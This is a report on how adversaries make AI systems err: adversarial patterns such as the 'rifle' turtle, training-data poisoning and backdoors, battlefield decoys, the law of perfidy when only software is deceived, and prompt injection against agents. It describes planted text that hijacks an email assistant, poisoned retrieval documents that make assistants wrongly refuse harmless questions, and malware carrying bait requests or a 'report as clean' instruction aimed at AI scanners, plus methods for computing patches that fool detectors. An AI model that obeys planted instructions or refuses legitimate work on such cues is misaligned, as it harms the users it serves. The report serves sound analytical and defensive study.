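# How adversaries make AI systems break the rules: decoys, false protected signs, human shields and prompt injection

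## How an outsider can make a machine break a rule

People can make an AI system commit a forbidden act without breaking into it. They change what its cameras record, what text it reads or what data it learned from, and the system makes the error while working normally. Armies have reason to worry because AI now helps them find and strike targets, as do companies and private users, because AI programs now read their email, browse the web and run commands for them. Computer scientists call the study of this problem adversarial machine learning, and lawyers have begun to ask who is responsible for the damage.

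The usual example is a plastic turtle, 3D-printed with a specially computed colour pattern for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). The researchers photographed it 100 times from many angles and ran the photographs through a standard image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 some other wrong label and labelled 2 correctly. It correctly labelled every photograph of an identical turtle without the pattern. The researchers had picked "rifle" at random from the available labels. When they tried to make the classifier label a baseball "espresso", they succeeded with 59 of 100 photographs.

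Earlier trick images tended to fail as soon as the camera moved or the light changed, so the team simulated many views of the turtle, varying the angle, distance, lighting and even printing errors. They then searched for the colouring that gave "rifle" the highest average log-probability across all the views, minus a penalty for looking different from an ordinary turtle. After "rifle", the most common answers were "revolver" and "holster", which are both close to the intended answer.

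In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical case in which such a classifier aims a gun. An occupying army guards a small town with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One market day, a vendor hands out turtle figurines printed by the enemy, and the guns kill dozens of people carrying the figurines home. The army faces public outrage and withdraws every gun.

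Kwik writes that this could happen with present technology, but the turtle experiment alone doesn't fully support that claim. Anyone could hand out finished turtles without access to the guns, but Athalye and colleagues relied on access to the classifier's internals to design theirs, computing how each change of colour moved its scores. An enemy would seldom have that access. Some attackers instead use a substitute model of their own and hope that what fools it will also fool the original. The experiment can't show how well this works against military systems.

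The turtle example does show that the error can be one no person would make. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) conclude that human control can therefore act as a fail-safe, because an operator looking at the same scene would catch the mistake. They also acknowledge that this safeguard can fail if the operator relies on an AI system for the picture of the scene, since an adversary can corrupt that picture too.

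### Induced violations and exploited compliance

The shooting in Kwik's story is an induced violation, which means that an outsider deliberately caused an AI system to break a rule without taking control of it. The army that used the guns is the "deployer", and the outsider is the "adversary". Both terms come from Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), the longer article behind the story. He avoids "attacker" and "defender" because those roles can switch depending on what the trick does.

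A machine has no legal duties, and the law of war binds the people who plan and decide on attacks. A machine's "breach" therefore means only that it brings about the outcome the rule exists to prevent. Whether any person broke the law depends on what each side knew and how much care it took. Outside war, the rule may be a statute, a company policy or the user's instructions.

An accident can look exactly like an attack from outside. Kwik remarks that a model might cope with a snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker, without anyone having planned it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), leaves ordinary design flaws out of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. But the same sticker becomes an attack when someone who has learned what it does puts it there on purpose. The error then occurs where the adversary wants it and as often as the adversary can arrange, rather than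 at some natural rate.

Ordinary hacking also falls outside the definition. When a hacker takes over someone else's drone and flies it at civilians, Kwik finds the legal position fairly simple: the hacker is conducting the attack. The turtle's maker, by contrast, never controls the gun. The distinction is less clear when an adversary plants a hidden trigger during training, which can give them brief and very precise influence over a whole fleet.

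When a user talks a chatbot out of its restrictions, NIST calls it a direct attack because the attacker is the system's primary user. In an indirect attack, a third party plants material where the system will come across it, often harming the user. Only indirect attacks can count as induced violations.

The reverse case is exploited compliance, in which the system follows its rule and the adversary benefits as a result. For example, a weapon may have a rule to call off a strike when it detects too many civilians near the target. Kwik describes an adversary who makes such a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent people on the roof of a military compound, so it calls off the strike. The system has the facts wrong but applies its rule correctly to them. An adversary can get the same result without deceiving any sensor by putting real civilians on the roof.

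Reducing one of these risks increases the other. If a weapon holds fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain, an adversary will find it harder to trick the weapon into attacking a market crowd, but easier to stop it from firing by faking the presence of civilians. Loosening the rule makes the fakes less effective but also removes some of the crowd's protection.

### How the systems work

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It turns these into a score for each possible label, such as 0.93 for "truck" and 0.02 for "bus", and returns the label with the highest score. That score is its confidence. A larger system can then act on the label, often only if the confidence passes a threshold.

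Engineers train the program by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing down what a truck looks like. The program may come to depend on features that a person would think irrelevant or couldn't see. High confidence means that the input strongly resembles what the model has learned to associate with a label. The label can still be wrong, and the turtle attack relies on this.

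The turtle is an adversarial input, which is an object, pattern, signal or text designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. To use one, an adversary only has to put it where the system will sense or read it.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the adversary tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes. This often doesn't require a spy in the laboratory, because developers gather data from all over the internet. NIST describes attackers buying up web domains that a published training set points to and replacing the content. Military developers are also exposed when outsiders label their data, and Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to do this for drone software.

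A backdoor is a poisoned response that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment that Kwik cites, researchers trained a program that reads handwritten digits to answer "8" whenever one particular pixel in the corner of the image was lit, whatever the digit. Otherwise the program worked normally, so a deployer who tested it on ordinary images would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

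Civilian cases mostly involve agents. An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software sends the model a prompt and reads the reply. If the reply names a tool, such as a web browser or an email program, the software runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the task is done. Text from a web page that the agent opens therefore enters the same prompt as its instructions, and the model can follow planted text as if it were a command.

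### The rules of war

Four ideas from the law of armed conflict recur below. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction requires each side to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only the military ones. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires each side to treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting.

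The rule of proportionality deals with civilians near a lawful target. A side may not launch an attack if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it expects. The rule doesn't outlaw every attack that kills civilians, and it sets no ratio. Someone has to judge before the attack, using the information available at the time, so false information about who is near a target can be very useful to an enemy.

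Both principles come with practical duties, called precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. These duties still apply when the other side has broken the law first.

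By contrast, much deception is legal. A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of war or abusing the enemy's trust in legal protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information as examples. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to rely on legal protection while intending to betray that trust, for instance by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way is illegal. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, a 2005 ICRC study found that the ban is part of customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states.

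Using a dummy tank is a lawful trick, but a soldier who pretends to be wounded in order to shoot his rescuer commits a crime. Both rules developed around people deceiving other people, so it isn't obvious whether a pattern that deceives only software is a lawful trick or a crime.

### What an adversary may want

Kwik sorts the possible aims into five strategies. He derives them from military logic and the technical literature, and doesn't claim to have found each one in use. Most of them involve false positives, where the system treats something as a target when it isn't one, or false negatives, where it fails to treat a real target as one.

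In a military false positive, a poisoned system might classify the deployer's own tanks as enemy tanks and fire on them. This is hard to achieve. Kwik thinks it probably needs a backdoor with a trigger the adversary chooses, because a deployer would soon notice if its machines kept destroying each other.

In a civilian false positive, the adversary tricks the machine in order to harm civilians. The market turtles are one example, and the patterned bags that Kwik imagines an adversary giving to villagers in front of a defensive gun turret are another. A weaker side can gain a great deal if its opponent's weapons appear to go berserk, because local people turn against the deployer, and the deployer may have to retire machines that otherwise work well.

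In an agnostic false positive, the adversary only wants the deployer to waste fire, and doesn't care whether the shot hits a bus or a tree so long as it misses the adversary's tank. Kwik cites a precedent from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports and German bombs fell on civilian neighbourhoods as a result. Presumably the British wanted to protect the real targets and did not want those homes destroyed.

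Adversaries use false negatives to hide real targets, for example with a fabric pattern on uniforms that stops a system from detecting the soldiers wearing them. Kwik distinguishes between making the system miss the soldiers altogether and making it give them a protected label such as "civilian" or "ICRC personnel". Both have the same result on the battlefield, but legally the first resembles camouflage and the second comes close to perfidy. The phantom civilians on the roof also count as false negatives, because they keep a real target from being struck.

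In Kwik's last strategy, which he calls random drop, the adversary makes the system less accurate without trying to cause any particular error. His example is smoke that blinds a guided bomb, which may still hit its target or may land in a field or a town. This is technically easier than causing a specific error, and it may be enough to make the deployer lose faith in the system and switch it off.

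Only some of the items on this list are induced violations. A weapon that fires on its owner's tanks goes against its owner's orders, but those tanks are lawful targets for the enemy, and no rule protecting civilians is involved unless bystanders die. A drone that overlooks a camouflaged soldier breaks no rule. The clear cases are false positives that kill civilians, whether the adversary wanted those deaths or was indifferent to them. Exploited compliance occurs when the adversary gains immunity through a protected label or a nonexistent crowd. The adversary's intention also matters because Kwik's test for when a countermeasure counts as an attack depends on what harm the adversary intended or could foresee.

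### The same two directions in civilian life

Similarly, an adversary can try to make a civilian agent act wrongly or stop. NIST classifies wrong actions mainly as integrity violations and stoppages as availability violations. In one NIST example of hijacking, a malicious email contains instructions for an AI model built into an email program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. In another of its examples, this time of stoppage, an attacker plants text stating that a chatbot isn't permitted to use its search tool, and the chatbot doesn't use it.

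An adversary can also exploit an agent's good behaviour to stop it from working. Many assistants fetch documents from a database before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that an adversary who can add a single document to the database can stop the assistant from answering a chosen question. The assistant replies that it lacks the information or that an answer would be unsafe. The attack works in part because developers train models to decline unsafe requests, and that part is a civilian example of exploited compliance. Even without a skilled adversary, harmful text among the retrieved documents can make models refuse harmless questions, though the effect varies by model (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2025).

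Attackers have already tried this outside the laboratory. The security company ESET found a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, placed in a comment, which computers skip when they run the file. The request was bait for AI tools that scan code for malware, because a tool that refused it might never reach the harmful part. ESET doesn't report that it worked. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a similar trick in spyware and quotes an analysis that rates it as practical against naive systems that pass the top of a file straight to a language model. Older detection methods, which match known patterns or watch what a program does, still work.

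Other malware authors have tried to make an AI scanner give a wrong answer rather than refuse. ESET mentions a code package with a planted instruction to ignore the malicious part and report the package as clean. A refusal may have the same effect as a false "clean" if the deployer's software lets through any file that raises no alarm, so ESET advises companies to run further checks when an AI scanner gives no answer.

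## Decoys and adversarial patterns that draw fire to the wrong target

A wooden rocket launcher and a computed colour pattern can both make a weapon fire at the wrong thing. The launcher would also fool many people, but the pattern fools only the software. Following a single picture through a targeting system shows where each takes effect.

### From sensor to shot

*Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system that finds camouflaged military vehicles. It wasn't built to shoot at them, but an armed system could begin in the same way. The sensors record an image in light or heat. A program called a detector then draws a box around anything in the image that may be a vehicle and gives each box a label and a confidence score, as a classifier does for a whole picture. The software discards every box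 that scores below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.1 to remove only the weakest candidates. An army would presumably want a much higher score before it fired. In an armed system, the last step would be the engagement, when a person or a program decides whether to shoot.

A dummy launcher takes effect at the first step, when the camera records something with the shape, size and perhaps the temperature of a real one. The detector correctly reports that the object looks like a launcher, and every later step works as designed. An analyst looking at the same picture might well mistake it for a launcher too.

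An adversarial pattern can make a detector give a bus the wrong label or a misleading score, even though the picture is accurate and a person would see a bus with strange paintwork. A human check is therefore more useful against a pattern than against a good dummy. Raising the confidence threshold may not help, since the detector can be highly confident when it is wrong.

Firing at an empty dummy in a field wastes a missile but breaks no rule protecting civilians. A strike becomes an induced violation when people live next to the dummy, or when what looks like a launcher is really a bus.

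### Dummies in Ukraine and Iran

Armies used dummies long before computers could recognise objects. In 1944 the Allies set up inflatable tanks in southern England to mislead Germany before the D-Day landings. Many modern dummies contain heat sources so that they also look real through a thermal camera, according to UNITED24 Media's *How this 100-year-old war trick is outsmarting Russian drones in Ukraine*. Crews can set up most inflatable ones within minutes.

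In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The decoys drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, an unnamed Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* (summarised in The Kyiv Independent, 2022). Ukraine then expanded production of the decoys.

The more recent evidence is less direct. Russian officials claimed in May 2025 to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot air defence systems, and claimed as many as five more later that year. Yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October, according to Modern War Institute's *False targets, real survivability*. Decoys would explain the gap, but so would exaggeration or counting single launchers as whole systems.

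On 26 January 2026 a Russian drone destroyed a full-size dummy F-16 at Kanatovo airfield in Ukraine, according to open-source analysts quoted by UNITED24 Media. One post about the strike describes the drone as equipped with Starlink satellite internet. If so, a person may have been watching through the drone's camera and steering it, and the dummy may have fooled that person rather than any software. Nobody has shown that AI picked the target in any of these Ukrainian cases. They are good evidence that dummies attract expensive weapons, but we can learn little from them about how often an AI system would mistake a dummy for a real target when a human analyst would not.

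The 2026 war on Iran has produced a lot of false evidence of decoys. Social media posts credited Iran with a fleet of 900,000 inflatable tanks, but The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) identifies the accompanying videos as AI fakes. A widely shared picture of a bombed runway with aircraft painted on it was also made with AI (Manojlović, 2026, *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*). Some viewers thought a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was a decoy, but no official has confirmed this. Checking is difficult because the US government has effectively told satellite companies not to publish images of the conflict, according to Jeremy Binnie of the defence intelligence company Janes.

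American intelligence provides better evidence. Iranian decoys left the United States unsure how many real weapons it had destroyed, according to The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours?* (2026), citing a *New York Times* report. The Pentagon had announced strikes on 11,000 military targets. An air force that can't tell what it has hit has a reason to strike again, so a decoy may keep drawing fire after the first missile.

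American forces also use decoys over Iran. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, describe wreckage of the ADM-160, a small flying decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar. They call the wreckage the clearest evidence so far that the United States is using these decoys there.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that his troops use AI in this war to analyse large volumes of data within seconds and that a human always makes the final decision. An Iranian dummy could therefore have deceived a model, an analyst or both, and none of these accounts shows which.

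### How to make a pattern that works from many angles

A pattern takes more computing than a dummy. The designer searches over many simulated views, as the makers of the turtle did. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[P\left(y\mid t(x,p)\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the object, such as a bus, and *p* is the pattern on it. The letter *t* stands for one set of viewing conditions (angle, distance and light level), and *T* is the whole range of conditions the designer draws from. So *t*(*x*, *p*) is a camera's picture of the patterned bus under those conditions. *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label *y*, such as "launcher", for that picture. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the conditions, and "arg max" picks out the pattern *p*\* with the highest average probability.

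Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives one pattern a "launcher" probability of 0.98 from above and 0.02 from the side, for an average of 0.50. Another pattern gets 0.60 from both directions, so it scores higher under the formula. Averaging the logarithm of the probability, as in the turtle experiment, penalizes a pattern even more heavily for failing completely from some angle.

The same method can hide an object if the designer lowers a score rather than raising one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, searched for patterns that reduce a detector's "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains any object. They added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce and a smoothness penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For strips placed around a car, the pattern cut the score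 by 33% without the smoothness penalty, by 81% with a moderate one and by 47% with a very heavy one, which left the strips almost a single colour.

### Why patterns fail outdoors

The formula does not cover conditions outside *T*, and the real world contains many that a designer leaves out or simulates badly. Woo and Lee compared computer tests with outdoor ones. When they inserted patterns into existing photographs, strips around the car cut the objectness score by 86%, and a panel on the roof cut it by 73%. Outdoors, the roof panel worked better. On a side street, printed roof panels cut the score by 66% to 80%, while strips cut it by 57% in one test and 25% in another.

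Woo and Lee credit the outdoor results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du and colleagues (2022). The tests used three cars, filmed from about the height of a ten-storey building and from a drone at 60 metres. Woo and Lee explain the reversal by arguing that strips on the ground have to sit in exactly the right place relative to the car, so a small error or a change of viewpoint spoils them, while a roof panel moves with the car. The panels were still unreliable. In a car park, cars carrying them kept between 21% and 75% of their normal score, depending on the car and the light.

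Some of the effect also comes from simply covering up the car. Woo and Lee measured average precision, a standard score that rewards a detector for finding real objects and avoiding false detections. It was 56% on ordinary images, 20% with a random pattern on the roof, and 6% with the computed roof panel. They attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns, but that is hard to reconcile with their roof panel figures, where the random pattern accounts for more than two thirds of the drop. The objectness score supports their claim better, because the random panel cut it by only 29%.

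Simulating a wider range of conditions doesn't reliably help either. When Woo and Lee added rain, fog and snow to the search, the resulting patterns reduced objectness less than before but lowered average precision slightly more. Having to work in every kind of weather may keep a pattern from working very well in any of them.

Distance is another difficulty. The metal tank in Wang and colleagues' images fills 0.0237% of the picture, at most about 1,200 of the camera's five million pixels, or a square some 35 pixels wide. Fine detail disappears at that size. *VFACamou* (2026) points out that a drone also keeps changing its distance and angle as it flies, so the pattern has to keep working from frame to frame. Many such patterns are also obvious to people, which makes them hard to use in the field.

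Like the turtle's makers, Woo and Lee assumed full access to the model, so their results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Their patterns hide vehicles, but drawing fire onto a bus is probably harder. To hide a vehicle, a pattern only has to push a score below the threshold. To create a false launcher, it has to push one particular label above the threshold and keep it there while the drone moves. The turtle did get a specific wrong label from most angles, but the program only had to name an object, not search a landscape for targets. Kwik suggests, without citing a test, that banners could make a weapon waste ammunition on buildings, which might be blocks of flats.

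Hiding a real target could also redirect fire indirectly. If a pattern lowers the score of a real launcher and a plain dummy stands nearby, the dummy becomes the highest-scoring candidate in the image. The adversary then needs only a hiding pattern, which is the easier kind.

### What several sensors change

An obvious defence is to observe the target with several kinds of camera at once. Wang and colleagues' drone carries three. One detects heat, one separates light into many narrow bands of colour, and one measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which varies with the surface they bounce off. Paint may hide a tank from one of these cameras but is unlikely to hide it from all three. The researchers trained a detector for each camera on pictures of real-looking and plastic vehicles, with "metal tank" and "plastic tank" as separate labels.

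The detectors then vote. The system accepts a vehicle if at least two detectors find the same kind in the same place, or if only one does but with confidence above 0.75. With all three cameras, average precision was 83%, compared with 73% to 77% for any single camera. The system found 70% of the vehicles, while the best single camera found 62%.

About 90% of the system's detections were correct, slightly fewer than the 92% for the colour-band camera alone. The vote mostly helped the system find more vehicles here, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to suppress false alarms. An army worried about firing at the wrong thing would benefit more from fewer false alarms.

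The thermal camera also missed a metal tank, because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects its surroundings. In a thermal image, an inflatable tank with a heater inside might look more like a tank than a real one does.

Wang and colleagues tested camouflage, not patterns designed to fool their detectors. Their voting rule accepts a detection from a single camera if its confidence is above 0.75, an exception that such patterns could exploit. The exception catches real vehicles that only one camera can see, but it would also let through a false target that one camera mistakes for a vehicle with that much confidence. Removing it would close this gap but miss some real vehicles.

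Other researchers are already designing patches that work against visible-light and infrared cameras together. Older patches often stop working on one of the two cameras when the surroundings change suddenly. *MEC-Patch* (2026) tested its patches over several kinds of terrain, and the detector either missed the target or its confidence fell by more than 0.4. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents patches for both kinds of camera that are designed to look less odd to people. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original surface, they scored 0.975, against 0.946 for an earlier design.

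*AdvDyn* (2026) describes infrared patches made from a material that changes its heat emission in response to an electric signal. In physical tests, fixed patches succeeded 77% of the time on average. Switchable patches succeeded up to 92% of the time in more complex surroundings, but that figure is a maximum, not an average, so it is unclear how much switching helps.

A second sensor therefore makes the adversary's job harder but not impossible. Opposing sides also adapt to each other's older technology. Kwik recounts for the Lieber Institute that Ukraine developed an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine had to adjust its detection software.

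### Counting the wrong strikes

Even a system that recognises real launchers well can fire most of its missiles at decoys. In an example with invented numbers, an adversary has 10 launchers and sets out 30 decoys, five of them beside homes. The system fires on 90% of the launchers it sees and 60% of the decoys.

| What the system sees | Number | Share it fires on | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 10 | 90% | 9 |
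| Decoys on open ground | 25 | 60% | 15 |
| Decoys beside homes | 5 | 60% | 3 |

The system strikes 9 real launchers and 18 dummies. A deployer who had tested it only on real launchers would have measured a 90% success rate and might be surprised that two in three strikes hit a dummy. Three of the strikes on dummies land beside homes.

The deployer could raise the confidence threshold. Suppose the system then fires on 70% of the launchers and 30% of the decoys. It strikes 7 launchers and 9 decoys, and on average one or two of the wrong strikes land beside homes. But if the adversary doubles the number of decoys and places them in the same way, the system again makes 18 wrong strikes, with an average of three beside homes. Decoys are cheap enough to make this realistic. Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman who compared a Russian missile costing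 up to $4 million with a decoy worth up to $25,000. At those prices, the money for one missile would buy 160 decoys.

### Lawful decoys and the people who live near them

Decoys are lawful ruses, and soldiers still have good reason to use them, because a missile that destroys a wooden launcher can't destroy anything else. The spokesman listed them with shelters and camouflage as ways to protect military equipment, and the Modern War Institute wants American air defence units to have more of them. Those units lack the equipment and training, and the authority to use decoys is held too high in the chain of command.

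The invented example supports this answer when missiles are scarce. Suppose the deployer has 15 missiles. Without decoys, it uses 9 on launchers and has 6 left for other targets. With 30 decoys, and no way to tell which of its 27 chosen targets are real, it hits about 5 launchers and 10 decoys and has no missiles left. Four more launchers and their crews survive. If the other 6 missiles would have hit power stations or blocks of flats, the decoys protect civilians too.

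Decoys on open ground would provide all of that benefit. Putting five of them beside homes may make them more convincing, especially if the adversary hides its real launchers in towns, but it also brings one or two of the 15 missiles down next to people who had no launcher near them. So the argument is a good defence of using decoys, but a much weaker one of placing them beside homes. The deployer still has its own duties of precaution, whether or not that placement legally makes the adversary an attacker.

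When there is no empty land to divert fire to, a deception can only move the harm from some civilians to others. Britain faced this problem in 1944, when Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 could not recognise a target. Its crews set the range before launch and relied partly on agents in Britain to learn where the bombs fell, without knowing that British intelligence controlled those agents.

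Many of the bombs were falling short of the centre, in the south-east of the city. The agents reported the locations of bombs that landed in the north-west but gave the times of those that landed in the south-east. Anyone who compared these reports with the launch times would conclude that the bombs were flying too far and would shorten the range. More bombs would then fall on the southern suburbs or the countryside beyond them, and fewer on the crowded centre. Britain later used similar false reports against the V-2 rocket.

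The planners expected fewer deaths in total. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, objected that the government had no right to decide which Londoners should be hit, and historians still disagree about how much the reports changed where the bombs fell. The case doesn't fit easily into Kwik's category of an adversary who doesn't care what the enemy hits, because the British planners cared a great deal where the bombs landed. People in the southern suburbs bore the added risk, and no one could ask for their consent without revealing the deception.

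## False protected signs and the ban on perfidy

A dummy launcher is meant to draw fire, while a false red cross is meant to prevent it and works only against an enemy that respects the real one. The law of war lets armies use dummy launchers freely but forbids them to kill people by posing as a hospital. This rule took shape when one person had to deceive another, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies when only a computer reads the sign.

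### What Article 37 forbids

Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* bans perfidy. The treaty text uses "adversary" for the side that is deceived, which in the cases below is the deployer of an AI system. Elsewhere in this report, "adversary" means the outsider who deceives.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's online guide *Perfidy and ruses of war* lists four conditions, all of which a deception must meet to break the ban on perfidy. One is that the act must invite the enemy's confidence. A soldier waving a white flag does this by asking the enemy to believe something, unlike a soldier hiding under a camouflage net.

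The enemy's confidence must also be in protection that the law of war grants, so a purely moral claim to mercy isn't enough. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) give an example from the sea in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*. By long custom, a warship may fly a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire. But a ship that fakes distress in order to attack commits perfidy, because it makes the enemy believe that the law requires a rescue.

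The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence. A soldier who surrenders sincerely and later grabs a rifle has not committed perfidy, although his captors may find it hard to tell what he intended when he surrendered.

Finally, the deception must lead to a death, an injury or a capture. If soldiers pose as civilians and blow up an unstaffed radar station, they don't break Article 37, because it doesn't cover damage to property. The victim can be someone other than the person deceived. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts on how international law applies to cyber operations, describes a unit that emails a false offer to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. Sean Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, explains in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020) that this breaks the rule even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because it deceived whoever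 sent the soldiers.

Israel and the United States, which haven't joined the Protocol, dispute what harm the ban covers, according to Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). The United States accepts that killing or wounding by perfidy is illegal, but not that capturing by perfidy is. The ICRC thinks customary law also bans capture by perfidy. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which still apply alongside the Protocol, forbid killing or wounding "treacherously" but don't mention capture.

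Experts also disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers failed attempts. Article 37 doesn't mention them, and the Tallinn experts couldn't agree, but the ICRC says in its commentary on the treaty that the ban does cover them.

### False signs that hurt nobody

Article 38 separately forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other protective emblems, signs and signals, even if no one gets hurt. Price gives the example of troops who send a small party forward under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. They misuse the flag but don't break Article 37.

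This rule protects the emblem rather than the status it signifies. Henderson and colleagues point out that a soldier who wears a false ICRC armband to scout a prison camp breaks the rule, while one who only tells the guards that he works for the ICRC technically doesn't. They apply the same reasoning to altering an enemy's targeting database so that a military headquarters appears as a hospital. They would call this perfidy only if the headquarters is directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. If it only handles supplies, they doubt that the change is illegal at all, unless the database marks hospitals with a picture of the emblem. But the word "hospital" could stop a targeting program from firing just as reliably as a picture of the emblem.

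In a similar case, the Tallinn experts couldn't agree whether a fake email from an "@icrc.org" address misuses the emblem when no red cross appears in it. Price would extend the rule to any sign of protected status that seems authoritative, including such an address.

Some betrayals bring a military advantage without any death, injury or capture. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy", a term he takes from the law professor Sean Watts. For example, a squad might put on civilian clothes to slip past a drone and then go home. This abuses the protection of civilians, but Article 37 doesn't forbid it. In 2008 Colombia freed hostages from the FARC guerrillas by using a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation, and lawyers have argued about the rescue ever since.

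Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), argues that states have narrowed the ban too far. In his view, they turned a principle that soldiers understood into a list of elements better suited to lawyers and courts. He warns that even one betrayal can permanently damage two enemies' ability to deal with each other on humanitarian matters. That damage doesn't depend on whether the betrayal killed anyone.

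### The convoy that no person saw

White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a scenario in which an AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a registry of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label. Minutes later the convoy, which has nobody on board, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and causes casualties among the defenders.

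This case clearly has most of the elements of perfidy. Armies must respect and protect medical vehicles, so planners who load a convoy with munitions and have it transmit humanitarian codes are inviting the other side to rely on legal protection. They intend to betray that reliance, and people get hurt. But Article 37 also requires an act that leads the adversary to "believe" something, which is harder to show because no person on the defending side had seen the convoy or formed any belief about it.

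The convoy may also break Article 38 as soon as it transmits the codes, if they are among the signals the treaty provides for. A convoy that passed as medical only by the way it moved might not break that rule, because a way of driving is neither an emblem nor a signal.

If the munitions had destroyed only unmanned vehicles, Article 37 wouldn't apply under any of these views, because White and colleagues also require harm to people. This limit will matter more as armies replace soldiers with machines, because more false convoys will then do serious damage without harming anyone.

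### The dispute over deceiving machines

The Tallinn experts disagreed about a related case in which an attacker sends malware disguised as a manufacturer's update to the pacemakers of enemy officials. The pacemakers install it and later malfunction, killing some of the officials. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, but a minority objected that the confidence betrayed must be a human being's.

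Price sides with the minority. He reads Article 37 as a rule about people, since an army can't kill or injure a computer, and computers have no beliefs. He adds that the rules for US military commissions and the International Criminal Court both refer to the confidence or belief "of one or more persons".

Price also thinks the law should stay this way. An army may use an enemy's passwords, because each side is legally responsible for guarding its own, and he sees no reason to give military computers more protection. A wider rule would also be hard to apply. Almost everything in computer networks is civilian, so malware can rarely hide without looking civilian, and Price expects armies would ignore a ban on such disguises. Under a wider rule, he suggests, designers might program their software to record that it accepted a file "due to civilian, non-combatant status", without changing how the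 software works.

Price accepts that his view can look arbitrary. Using the same malware becomes perfidy if the pacemaker's owner has to approve the update on a phone, because it then fools a person, but not if the malware first switches off the approval step. He replies that the officials are lawful targets in every version, and that the wrong under Article 37 is the deception. If the attack deceives no person, he argues, the death doesn't make people trust each other's word any less.

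These arguments fit pacemakers better than targeting systems. A pacemaker installs an update because the file passes technical checks, and legal status plays no part. The surveillance system in the convoy case has a "medical" label because the law protects medical vehicles, and the weapons hold fire because of that label. The camouflage problem is also much smaller for trucks, because a truck full of munitions doesn't have to transmit humanitarian codes, whereas malware may have to look civilian to work at all.

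William Boothby, one of the main contributors to the Tallinn Manual, describes a case closer to the convoy, which Velenczei recounts in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025). An army programs a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, and the enemy uses one to get close and attack. The enemy is clearly inviting confidence, but it is unclear whether the weapon can have any. Velenczei cites research finding that AI systems approximate some parts of belief, such as expecting a pattern to recur, but can't form beliefs. She concludes that, as lawyers currently understand Article 37, an AI system has little or no capacity to be deceived.

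In 2024 Kwik described the two possible readings of Article 37. In the first, a weapon is an extension of its deployer's will, so anyone who fools the weapon also fools the deployer. In the second, which he preferred, the article refers to a human being, and a machine merely executes its programming.

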